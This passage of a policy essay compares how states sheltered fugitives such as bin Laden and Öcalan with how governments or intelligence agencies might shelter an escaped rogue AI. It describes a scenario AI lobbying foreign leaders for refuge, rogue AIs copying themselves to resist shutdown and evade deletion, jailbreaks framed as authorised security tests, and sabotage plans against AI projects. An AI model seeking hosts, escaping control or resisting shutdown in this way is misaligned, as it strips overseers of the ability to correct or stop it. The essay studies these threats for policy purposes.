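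The 9/11 Commission estimates that bin Laden paid the Taliban $10 million to $20 million a year for safe haven, one to two thirds of al-Qaeda's $30 million annual budget. Al-Qaeda also helped the Taliban fight the Northern Alliance, the main armed opposition. In return, its members could enter Afghanistan without visas, drive cars with defence ministry number plates and bring in cash on the state airline. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people trained in camps that bin Laden supported.

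The political scientist Daniel Byman describes a much looser arrangement in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005). A passive sponsor lets a terrorist group raise money, recruit or hide on its territory, although it could act against the group. Byman argues that governments do this when the group has sympathisers in the country, poses no threat to the government, and can be ignored with few consequences. The Taliban may have started out as passive sponsors, but they were soon sheltering al-Qaeda and relying on it in their war.

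### Bin Laden's broken promises

The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, wanted bin Laden to keep quiet. In an early private meeting, Omar told him that he considered the media useless, according to an insider's account in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Bin Laden promised to be discreet but gave CNN an inflammatory interview in March 1997. Omar then "invited" him to move to Kandahar, the Taliban's base, probably to control him more easily. In February 1998, bin Laden publicly called on Muslims to kill Americans.

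The Taliban later let bin Laden give another interview so that he could renounce terrorism. Instead, he repeated his call to kill Americans and claimed the right to use weapons of mass destruction. The Taliban still didn't expel him, according to *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias 2004), a collection of declassified State Department cables.

Some Taliban officials felt that bin Laden was deciding their foreign policy, and Asharq Al-Awsat reports that they wanted him out because he kept rejecting Omar's orders. Other accounts support them. The researchers Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn, whose study Common Dreams (2011) covered, interviewed Taliban officials and called the relationship "complicated and often tense", though Taliban officials had good reason after 2001 to distance themselves from al-Qaeda. The Egyptian militant Abu'l Walid al-Masri, who worked with both bin Laden and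 the Taliban, left a detailed account of bin Laden's dealings with Omar. Common Dreams (2010) says he came to sympathise with the Afghan cause more than bin Laden did, so he may have been inclined to take Omar's side.

There is some evidence that Omar gave bin Laden more freedom. One American intelligence report quoted bin Laden as saying that Omar let him act in any country, as long as he didn't claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. Bin Laden may have been boasting. But in December 1998 the American embassy in Pakistan reported in a cable that Omar was moving towards pan-Islamism, the idea of a common Muslim cause across borders, and might be under bin Laden's influence (National Security Archive, 2009).

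In the summer of 2001, Omar reportedly opposed a major al-Qaeda attack on the United States. The Taliban hoped to finally defeat the Northern Alliance that year, and an attack could bring the Americans into the war. Several senior al-Qaeda members sided with Omar. Bin Laden replied that Omar had no authority to stop al-Qaeda from fighting outside Afghanistan, and went ahead. Much of this account comes from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the captured planner of the attacks, and the commission warns that it is probably incomplete.

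Omar also needed bin Laden's help. On 9 September 2001, al-Qaeda agents posing as journalists killed the Northern Alliance's leader, Ahmed Shah Massoud, and the Taliban began their delayed offensive the next day. Al-Qaeda's military commander, Mohammed Atef, had hoped that Massoud's death would make the Taliban less angry about the attack on America.

### The requests and the Saudi promise

American officials contacted the Taliban about bin Laden 33 times before the September 11 attacks, 30 of them under President Clinton. In March 1997 a senior Taliban official asked where they were supposed to send him, since Saudi Arabia and Sudan had already expelled him. He said the real problem was that the United States didn't recognise the Taliban government.

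Saudi Arabia came closest to a deal. In June 1998 its intelligence chief, Prince Turki, got Omar to promise to give up bin Laden. Dawn reports Turki's later claim that a Taliban envoy repeated the promise in July. On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan, killing 20 to 30 people but probably missing bin Laden by a few hours. When Turki returned in September, Omar refused to keep his promise, and the two men shouted at each other. Saudi Arabia suspended diplomatic relations.

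Turki blames the missile strikes for Omar's change of mind. The timing fits, and after the strikes two Taliban clerics ruled that Muslims had a duty to protect bin Laden. But Turki had a reason to say he had nearly succeeded, and it is unclear whether Omar ever meant to keep his word.

Two days after the strikes, Omar phoned the State Department, the only time he is known to have spoken directly to an American official. He suggested that Clinton resign and asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. The Americans sent evidence, but the Taliban said it was too general. One of Omar's aides told an American diplomat, "It is unbelievable that this small man did this to you." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Taliban Clears Saudi Bombing Suspect* (1998), Afghanistan's chief justice closed a three-week inquiry that November by declaring bin Laden a free man.

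Taliban officials contradicted one another about support for bin Laden. Their envoy to the United Nations said that 80 per cent of Taliban officials opposed his presence, but their foreign minister said that Afghans would overthrow the Taliban for handing him over. The Independent reported that some senior officials called him a problem, while those close to Omar promised to defend their guest to the last drop of Afghan blood. Some of this may have been stalling, but the disagreement seems real, since Omar had at least one subordinate executed for opposing his support of bin Laden.

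Some officials considered paying the Taliban for bin Laden. A Pakistani official suggested that the United States buy him, and two State Department officials proposed that the Saudis offer the Taliban $250 million, at least 12 times what bin Laden paid them in a year. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, objected to giving so much money to such a regime, and the idea was dropped.

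In October 1999 the Taliban also offered to have bin Laden tried by a panel of Islamic scholars, or monitored in Afghanistan by the United Nations or an organisation of Muslim countries, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004). Either offer could have let Omar save face. But monitoring would have left bin Laden in Afghanistan, and the Americans had little reason to expect a conviction because the Taliban's own court had recently cleared him.

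### Sanctions on a government with little to lose

On 15 October 1999, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1267 that the Taliban hand bin Laden over to a country that would put him on trial. Starting a month later, UN members had to freeze the Taliban's funds and stop most flights by its aircraft. In December 2000, the council added an arms embargo in Resolution 1333, which covered the Taliban but not the Northern Alliance because the drafters wanted it to hurt the Taliban on the battlefield.

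In November 1999 American officials thought the first sanctions might be working, because Omar had reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave. But the 9/11 Commission's chapter on these years, *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, says that by the end of 1999 the Taliban's ministers had voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. The sanctions had no visible effect on Omar, who didn't care about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. Only Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had ever recognised his government, so most countries had no diplomatic relations to cut off.

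Pakistan had far more influence over the Taliban, but it kept giving them military help after the arms embargo. The United States had already imposed sanctions on Pakistan over its nuclear weapons, and Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott feared that any more would bankrupt the country and cause chaos. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, proposed sending Pakistani special forces to capture bin Laden, and the Americans agreed to help train them. The plan ended when General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999.

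### Why Omar refused

Al-Qaeda's money and fighters gave the Taliban a practical reason to keep bin Laden. Omar also had a religious reason. His title, Commander of the Faithful, implied authority over Muslims well beyond Afghanistan, and handing a Muslim guest to a non-Muslim government would have damaged that claim. Taliban officials also said Pashtun custom required them to protect anyone who sought refuge. This was a convenient excuse, but Omar held to it even when it threatened his rule.

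The Taliban also had reasons to distrust American promises. In September 2000 the American ambassador to Pakistan, William Milam, told a Taliban official that the United States "was not out to destroy the Taliban" (Elias, *The Taliban File Part IV*, 2005). He also said that expelling bin Laden would end the international sanctions (China Daily, *Envoy urged Osama's expulsion before 9/11*, 2005). But the United States had other complaints, including the Taliban's treatment of women, and Milam promised only a different kind of relationship once bin Laden was gone. Some American officials had been pressing for secret aid to the Northern Alliance since 1999. The Taliban could reasonably expect more demands after giving up bin Laden, when they would have nothing else to bargain with.

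American threats weren't very convincing either. Diplomats repeatedly warned the Taliban that the United States would hold them responsible for any attack by bin Laden. But after August 1998 the United States didn't strike at him again before September 2001, partly because officials doubted their intelligence and worried about killing bystanders. It also didn't retaliate after al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000, killing 17 American sailors.

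### The ultimatum and the war

On 20 September 2001 President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over every al-Qaeda leader in Afghanistan, close the training camps and let Americans inspect them. He said the demands weren't open to negotiation. The same day, an assembly of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but the White House rejected this as inadequate. Omar still wouldn't give him up. American bombing began on 7 October. A week later a senior Taliban official offered to discuss sending bin Laden to another country if the bombing stopped and the Americans provided evidence, and Bush refused.

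The Taliban fled Kabul in mid-November and had lost every major city by early December. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda's expenses fell after 2001 because it no longer supported the Taliban, its training camps or an army. Bin Laden escaped to Pakistan, where American forces killed him in 2011. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021.

By late September 2001, Omar could hardly have doubted that the Americans would attack. His refusal shows that a credible threat isn't always enough. But the demand had also grown from one man to a whole organisation, and meeting it might have forced the Taliban to fight al-Qaeda in the middle of a civil war.

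### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Three years later American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans: Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, whom they described as an intelligence officer, and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, who had worked for the Libyan state airline. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, refused to hand them over. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales to it. The next year it froze some of Libya's money abroad and banned the sale of some oil equipment to Libya, but it still allowed the country to sell its oil.

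Gaddafi held out for years, but by 1998 support for the sanctions was weakening, with African governments announcing they would stop observing the flight ban. In August the United States and Britain, which had insisted on a trial in one of their own countries, offered to hold it in the Netherlands, before Scottish judges and under Scottish law. The Security Council promised to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reassured Gaddafi that nobody would use the trial to undermine his government.

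Libya handed over the two men on 5 April 1999, and the council suspended the sanctions the same day. The judges convicted Megrahi in 2001 and acquitted Fhimah.

It is hard to know how much of this the sanctions achieved, because oil prices had also collapsed in 1998 and Gaddafi faced an Islamist revolt at home. But Libya stood to gain relief from the sanctions, and the new offer let Gaddafi say that he hadn't surrendered his citizens to an American or British court.

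### Syria and Abdullah Öcalan

Abdullah Öcalan led the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began an armed campaign against Turkey in 1984. He lived mainly in Syria and Syrian-controlled Lebanon, although Syria denied it. Turkey was damming the Euphrates upstream of Syria, and the PKK gave Syria something to bargain with in the dispute over water. In 1987 Syria promised to restrain the group but continued to shelter Öcalan.

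Turkey lost patience in the autumn of 1998 and moved troops to its border with Syria. On 1 October President Süleyman Demirel said that Turkey reserved the right to retaliate against Syria. Egypt and Iran mediated. Öcalan left Syria on 9 October, less than four weeks after a Turkish general had made the first public threat near the border.

Syria took the threat seriously for good reasons. The Turkish army was much stronger than Syria's and had repeatedly crossed into Iraq to fight the PKK. Turkey also had a military agreement with Israel, so Syria could imagine a war on two fronts. The Soviet Union no longer existed to protect Syria.

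Turkey had wanted Öcalan in custody but settled for his departure. On 20 October, in an agreement signed in Adana, Turkey, Syria promised to ban the PKK and stated that Öcalan wasn't in the country and couldn't return. It didn't have to admit that it had sheltered him. As in bin Laden's case, expulsion only moved him elsewhere, but Turkey kept pressing the countries he fled to. Öcalan sought refuge in Russia, Italy and Greece before Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999.

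### When pressure worked

| Host | What others demanded | Why the host valued the person | What it risked by refusing | What it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1996 | Bin Laden's expulsion | His investments, which were shrinking | More sanctions and isolation | Letting him leave for Afghanistan |
| Taliban, to August 2001 | Bin Laden, for trial abroad | Money and fighters for a civil war | Sanctions it hardly felt and doubtful threats | No arrangement that both sides trusted |
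| Taliban, after 11 September 2001 | All of al-Qaeda's leaders, and the camps | The same | Invasion | Very little |
| Libya, 1999 | Two suspects, for trial | They were citizens and perhaps its own agents | Continued limits on flights and its oil industry | A Scottish trial in the Netherlands |
| Syria, 1998 | Öcalan and an end to support for the PKK | A way to put pressure on Turkey | War with a stronger neighbour | His departure, without admitting anything |

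The demand was fairly clear in every case, so clarity doesn't explain why the Taliban held out. The hosts differed more in what they would lose by complying. Gaddafi didn't need the two suspects to stay in power, and a war would have hurt Syria far more than giving up Öcalan. The Taliban were using al-Qaeda to win a war of their own, much as a government might come to depend on a rogue AI. Libya and Syria also had a way to give in without complete humiliation, which Omar never had.

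Four countries are too few to show which difference mattered most, and they aren't fully comparable. The Lockerbie suspects were Libya's own citizens, so handing them over risked exposing Gaddafi's government more than it meant betraying a guest. Turkey could invade Syria by land within days, so the quick success there is weak evidence about threats against a country far away.

Rewards create a different problem, because a host whose aid depends on terrorists still being on its territory has a reason not to defeat them. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (2011), by the political scientist Navin Bapat, examines this incentive in American aid to states that are supposed to be fighting such groups. A single payment on delivery, like the $250 million for bin Laden, would avoid the problem, although it might encourage other governments to take in wanted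 men and wait for an offer.

### Force without the host's consent

A state attacked by a sheltered group may want to strike the group without the host state's consent. The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Some governments claim that self-defence allows them to strike a group in another country if that country is *unwilling or unable* to stop it. Under this doctrine, the host doesn't have to be responsible for the group's attacks in the way that Iran became responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

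In *"Unwilling or Unable"* (2012), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks traced the test to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces in a neutral state that failed to stop them. She found that governments had rarely explained how to apply the test, so she proposed rules. The victim state should first seek the host's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat and give it time to respond. The victim state should then fairly assess how much control the host has over the area, whether the host's plan would work and how the host has behaved before.

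The most basic objection is that the doctrine may not be law. Deeks found over a century of state practice that seemed to support it, but no case in which a government clearly said it followed the test because the law required it. The United States and several allies have since used the doctrine to justify attacks on Islamic State in Syria. The lawyer Olivier Corten argued in 2016 that too few states had accepted it for it to be binding, and Mexico and Brazil have criticised it at the United Nations. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice also described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by another state.

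Critics also worry about abuse, because the victim decides for itself whether the host has failed. In practice, only countries with strong armed forces can use the doctrine, and they use it mostly against weaker ones. A host that is trying to stop a group but can't may be hit by foreign missiles even though it has done nothing wrong.

Most governments accepted the American case for self-defence in 2001. The Security Council had recognised the right to self-defence the day after the attacks, and the Taliban had refused for years to hand over bin Laden. But the Taliban had taken al-Qaeda's money and military help, so the war is a weak precedent for attacking a host that merely failed to act.

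An American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on the balcony of a house in Kabul on 31 July 2022. In a 2020 deal for the withdrawal of American troops, the Taliban had promised not to let al-Qaeda use Afghanistan to threaten the United States. American officials said that senior members of the Haqqani network, a powerful Taliban faction, had known he was in Kabul. The Taliban said they hadn't known, and each side accused the other of breaking the deal. If the American account is right, losing power for 20 years didn't stop some Taliban leaders from sheltering the head of al-Qaeda again.

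## Which states would take in a rogue AI

A government's willingness to host a rogue AI is a separate question from its ability to run one. The Taliban sheltered bin Laden while they were fighting a civil war and had few foreign friends to lose. Some governments are as isolated today, but they may not have the chips to run an AI, and the countries with the most chips can get good models in other ways.

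### Why states back foreign rebels

Governments back foreign rebels often enough that researchers can compare many cases. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, by the political scientist Idean Salehyan, calls funding, harbouring and sponsoring rebels one of the most common strategies states use against foreign enemies. A rebel group, like a rogue AI, has its own goals and can hurt its sponsor's rival while the sponsor denies involvement.

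In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham asked why some rebel groups get foreign help and others don't. Their data cover civil wars since the Second World War and record each rebel group's strength relative to the government it fought and any support it received from other states. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

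A rebel group was more likely to find a sponsor if the government it was fighting had an enemy abroad or foreign backing of its own, or if the group had sympathisers in other countries. Moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support, because a very weak group offers a sponsor little in return, while a very strong one can manage without help and has little reason to accept a sponsor's conditions.

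If the same pattern held for AI, the most likely hosts would be rivals of the country where the AI was built, which would usually be the United States. They would most likely take in an AI that was capable enough to be worth protecting but still short of chips or money. The comparison is loose because rebels mostly fight outside the sponsor's country, so a sponsor that loses control of them usually suffers less than a government that loses control of an AI on its own networks. An AI also has no ethnic or religious kin abroad, so one of the ties that the study found would not apply.

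### Five countries compared

The table compares four rivals of the United States with Brazil, a middle power that hosts Agent-4 in Veld's scenario. The electricity figures are rough estimates of 2025 output in terawatt-hours (TWh).

| | North Korea | Russia | Iran | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | No public count; probably few | Thousands, mostly smuggled (estimate) | No public count; probably few | Far more than the other four, including its own | Can buy them legally |
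| Electricity | 25 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 400 TWh, with shortages | Over 10,000 TWh | 750 TWh |
| Existing sanctions | UN sanctions since 2006 | Western sanctions, much heavier since 2022 | American, and UN again since September 2025 | Limits on chips, but wide trade | None on the country, but high American tariffs in 2025 |
| Record with outlaws | Took in nine Japanese hijackers in 1970 | Protects criminal hackers and Snowden | Has let al-Qaeda leaders stay, some in custody | Hong Kong let Snowden leave | Refused for years to extradite an Italian militant |
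| Other access to AI | Open-weight models, false accounts | Its own weaker models, open-weight models | Open-weight models | Its own leading developers | Ordinary accounts, open-weight models |

Electricity would hardly limit any of these states. The 10,000-chip operation in Clymer's story would use about 0.11 TWh a year, or 0.4 per cent of North Korea's supply. Chips would be harder to get. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. That model normally holds eight AI chips, so the shipments contained roughly 8,900. That would be enough to run many copies of a rogue AI, but not to keep up with American AI training.

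*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, put China's share of the computing power of known AI supercomputers at 15 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

North Korea and Iran have strong motives to host a rogue AI but little hardware to run it on. North Korea has the money to smuggle in more. Chainalysis estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, several times the cost of renting 10,000 chips for a year. Few suppliers would knowingly deal with the country, but a front company could plausibly obtain one server.

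China could run a rogue AI on a large scale, but it has good models of its own and a lot of trade to lose. It would have more reason to study an escaped American model than to let it work freely.

Brazil could buy the chips, but sheltering a rogue AI would risk its access to the companies that sell them. Its protection might also end after an election, as any elected government's could. President Lula refused in 2010 to extradite Cesare Battisti, whom Italy had convicted of four murders, but a later president ordered his extradition in 2018.

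Of the five states, Russia is the most plausible host because it comes closest to having both the motive and the means, though it may not be willing. It has long used people it doesn't employ to do work for it, it is already under heavy sanctions, and its smuggled chips could support a sizeable operation.

### When hosting would pay

A simple calculation shows how a government might weigh the offer. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Suppose hosting brings a gain of 10 if the government stays in control and a loss of 50 if it doesn't. Foreign sanctions or attacks cost it an expected 3 either way. If *p* is the chance of keeping control, hosting pays when:

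10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 3 > 0

This simplifies to 60*p* > 53, so the government needs to be more than 88 per cent sure of staying in control.

An open-weight model reduces what the rogue AI adds. If the government can already get 7 of the 10 from a model it downloads for free, hosting adds only 3. Even if the government were certain it could control the rogue AI, that gain would at most offset the penalty.

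| Situation | Added gain | Loss | Penalty | Chance of control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure regime, no good alternative | 10 | 50 | 3 | Over 88% |
| Regime with little left to lose | 10 | 10 | 3 | Over 65% |
| Secure regime with an open-weight model | 3 | 50 | 3 | Never pays |
| Regime with little to lose and an open-weight model | 3 | 10 | 3 | Never pays |
| Secure regime with an open-weight model, sure of secrecy | 3 | 50 | 0 | Over 94% |
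| The same, with little left to lose | 3 | 10 | 0 | Over 77% |

A regime that expects to fall anyway has less to lose by hosting a rogue AI, so desperate governments are more worrying than merely hostile ones. The last two rows show that the penalty matters most when the AI adds little. If the government could use an open-weight model instead, even a small penalty rules out hosting, but only if the government expects to be found out.

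In practice, a government would have to guess its chance of controlling the AI, which the calculation assumes it knows. An AI that wrote to many governments would benefit from their mistakes. Suppose the true chance of control is too low to justify hosting, but each of 30 governments independently has a 5 per cent chance of overestimating it enough to accept. The chance that at least one accepts is then about 79 per cent. A government that accepted would therefore tend to be one that had overestimated its chance of control.

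### Open-weight models as an alternative

The strongest reason to doubt that a state would shelter a rogue AI is that open-weight models, which are free to download, are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's scale, which combines many tests into a single score.

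In its table, for example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2. The scores are imprecise enough that the likely ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 overlap.

Other measurements show a longer delay. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), said the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months in October 2026 for hacking, the skill a hostile state would care about most. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team behind a private test called WeirdML, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model for public tests more easily than for private ones.

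Even so, an open-weight model that is half a year behind can do a lot of damage. The hackers who attacked Taiwan in July 2026 used freely available agent software. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that they got past the models' safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised security test, so they didn't have to modify the models. The newsletter also reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack on its own systems because the leading commercial models refused to process the evidence. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

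These comparisons use models that companies have released. An escaped AI might be an internal model months ahead of any released one, like the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A host could then gain a lead of a year or more over the best open-weight model. But the lead would shrink as new open models appeared, unless the AI could keep improving itself, while a loss of control might be permanent. A government that expected a war next month would care less about these long-term drawbacks than one planning for the next decade.

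### The American order of June 2026

A government might still want a rogue AI because it fears losing access to all other AI systems. That fear became more realistic on 12 June 2026, when the United States suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after their release. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards for public use.

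The order was a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, and relied on a 2018 law about exports of sensitive technology. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal analysis, calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

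The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. As far as Anthropic knew, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government didn't publish its evidence. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos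 and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about the models.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Engadget, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that during the same weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request.

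Europeans took the order as a warning. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, Fried quotes a French government advisory council that called the order "the materialization of the kill switch". She argues that governments should now plan for losing an essential AI service with little notice. Agent-4 makes a similar argument in its letter to foreign leaders, and the June 2026 order is a real example that supports it.

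The order is a weaker argument for hosting a rogue AI than it first appears. It affected two models for less than three weeks, and it changed little for Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, where Anthropic already didn't offer its models. The governments it alarmed were mostly American allies and trading partners, which have the most to lose from being caught with an escaped AI.

These governments can also protect themselves more safely by running an open-weight model on their own servers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that interventions like the June order make such models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. A country worried about being cut off would probably download one long before it considered sheltering a rogue AI.

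That option could become less useful. Chinese companies don't publish all their models, and Epoch's table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's own service. Governments could also agree to limit new releases, as Hayum's report on sovereign agents recommended. Existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind newer models. If an ageing open-weight model supplied only 2 of the 10 in the example above, hosting would be worthwhile above a 91 per cent chance of control, or 72 per cent for the regime with little left to lose. Limits on open-weight models would leave hackers with fewer tools, but would make an escaped AI more valuable to any state that couldn't get a good model elsewhere.

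### Rulers who fear a rival

The governments with the least to lose from sanctions are mostly autocracies, and autocrats have a particular reason to distrust a powerful AI. Many take precautions against being overthrown, known as *coup-proofing*, such as splitting the security forces into competing bodies so that no single commander can seize the capital. An AI that ran the cyberdefences, read the army's messages and advised the police would undo much of this protection.

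Russia has seen how a useful outsider can turn on the government. The Wagner group, a private army led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought for Russian interests in Syria, Africa and Ukraine. In June 2023 it seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. The mutiny ended within about a day, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The episode gives President Putin a reason to be wary of armed proxies, but he had tolerated Wagner for years because it was useful.

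According to the Cairo Review, China's government wants "self-reliant and controllable" technology and insists that the state have the final say over military AI. A foreign system that resists shutdown would fit poorly with both aims. However, China wrote these principles for its own developers, and they might not stop an intelligence service from experimenting with a captured American model.

A ruler could also see an AI as protection against the people around him. It has no relatives to put in power and no troops loyal to it, and it could monitor his generals constantly. A president who fears a coup next year more than an eventual AI takeover might take it in for that reason alone. He would weigh his own potential losses, which could be much smaller than the country's if he expected to lose power anyway.

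### Hosts inside the state

An intelligence service might take in a rogue AI without consulting the president. One copy of a large model fits on a single server, so the service could run it from its existing budget in a building already closed to outsiders. An army faction, a regional governor or a state-owned company could do the same. A. Q. Khan's laboratory sold centrifuges for years under the secrecy that protected Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, and a secret AI project would offer similar cover.

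One part of a state may find hosting a rogue AI more attractive than the state as a whole would, because it would get the credit for any stolen secrets while sanctions would fall mostly on the rest of the country. In the example above, suppose a spy agency would gain 10 from hosting, lose 10 if the AI got out of control, and its share of the expected penalty were only 1. The agency would need a 55 per cent chance of keeping control for hosting to be worthwhile, compared with 88 per cent for a government weighing the effects on the whole country.

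Unclear authority makes it easier for a state to keep a rogue AI. The Cairo Review found that even in the United States it was uncertain who had the power to decide whether Fable 5 should stay available, and officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised. An agency that found an escaped AI could keep it, saying it needed to analyze it, while others disputed who was responsible for deleting it.

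The arrangement would also be hard for outsiders to understand. If the agency used the AI to attack another country, the state would be legally responsible, but the president might honestly deny knowing about it. If a foreign government threatened him, he would have to find the server before he could comply.

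## Demands, sanctions and attacks against a state that hosts an AI

A government that learns another state is sheltering a rogue AI can ask the host to delete it, cut off the host's chips and trade, or attack the servers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for threatening another country's AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The plan mainly concerns rival superpowers.

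### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument starts with a country racing to build an AI far more capable than anyone else's. The country could use the AI to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would harm the rivals, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start. The name echoes *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

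Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Insiders or hackers then secretly sabotage the training so that the AI turns out worse than expected. If that fails, the attacker openly attacks the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bombs the data centre or threatens other things the rival values. They say the rival could do little to prevent this, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one.

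Some people who favour threatening host states with sabotage want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also intend the threat to help with inspections, because a country that fears sabotage may prefer to show outsiders that a data centre only runs ordinary services.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the plan's nuclear comparison. They argued that sabotage might only delay an AI project, and that threatening it could make a crisis worse. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't see enough of each other's AI progress. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm, so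 a government might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worried that the plan's red lines were unclear and might come too late for anyone to react.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or perfectly clear red lines. The original paper had claimed that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. It also said that powerful countries can already sabotage each other's AI projects, so they might as well manage the danger.

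These replies are fairly convincing for two superpowers with enormous data centres and thousands of staff, but less so for a host with one server and a few trusted engineers, who might not use Slack. One server needs no large cooling plant or power station that an attacker could threaten. MAIM fits better if the host tries to help the AI build a successor, which would take a large data centre. The threat of sabotage might therefore keep a host from expanding the AI, even if it couldn't make the host give the AI up.

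A host that already has the AI is also harder to influence than a government that is only considering it. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps a target from starting something, from *compellence*, which makes it act or stop. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down visibly. If the host has nuclear weapons, as Russia and North Korea do, a threat to bomb its data centre is less believable.

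Hendrycks and colleagues write that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires dangerous AI to stay in the hands of "rational actors". They would deal with terrorists and small pariah states mainly by denying them chips and model weights, but chip controls can't remove an AI that is already in the country.

A government cannot obey a demand to shut down an AI that it can no longer switch off. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that anyone could deter the AI directly. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they warn that sanctions, legal penalties and even force might not influence a system that can copy itself and find its own computers. Threats could also give the AI a reason to spread sooner.

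### Proving that an AI is gone

When Libya gave up the two Lockerbie suspects, everyone could see that they had arrived. A host state can't show in the same way that it has given up an AI, because it could give the developer one copy of the weights and keep another. The trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up about 1 terabyte and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a copy abroad in about 13 minutes.

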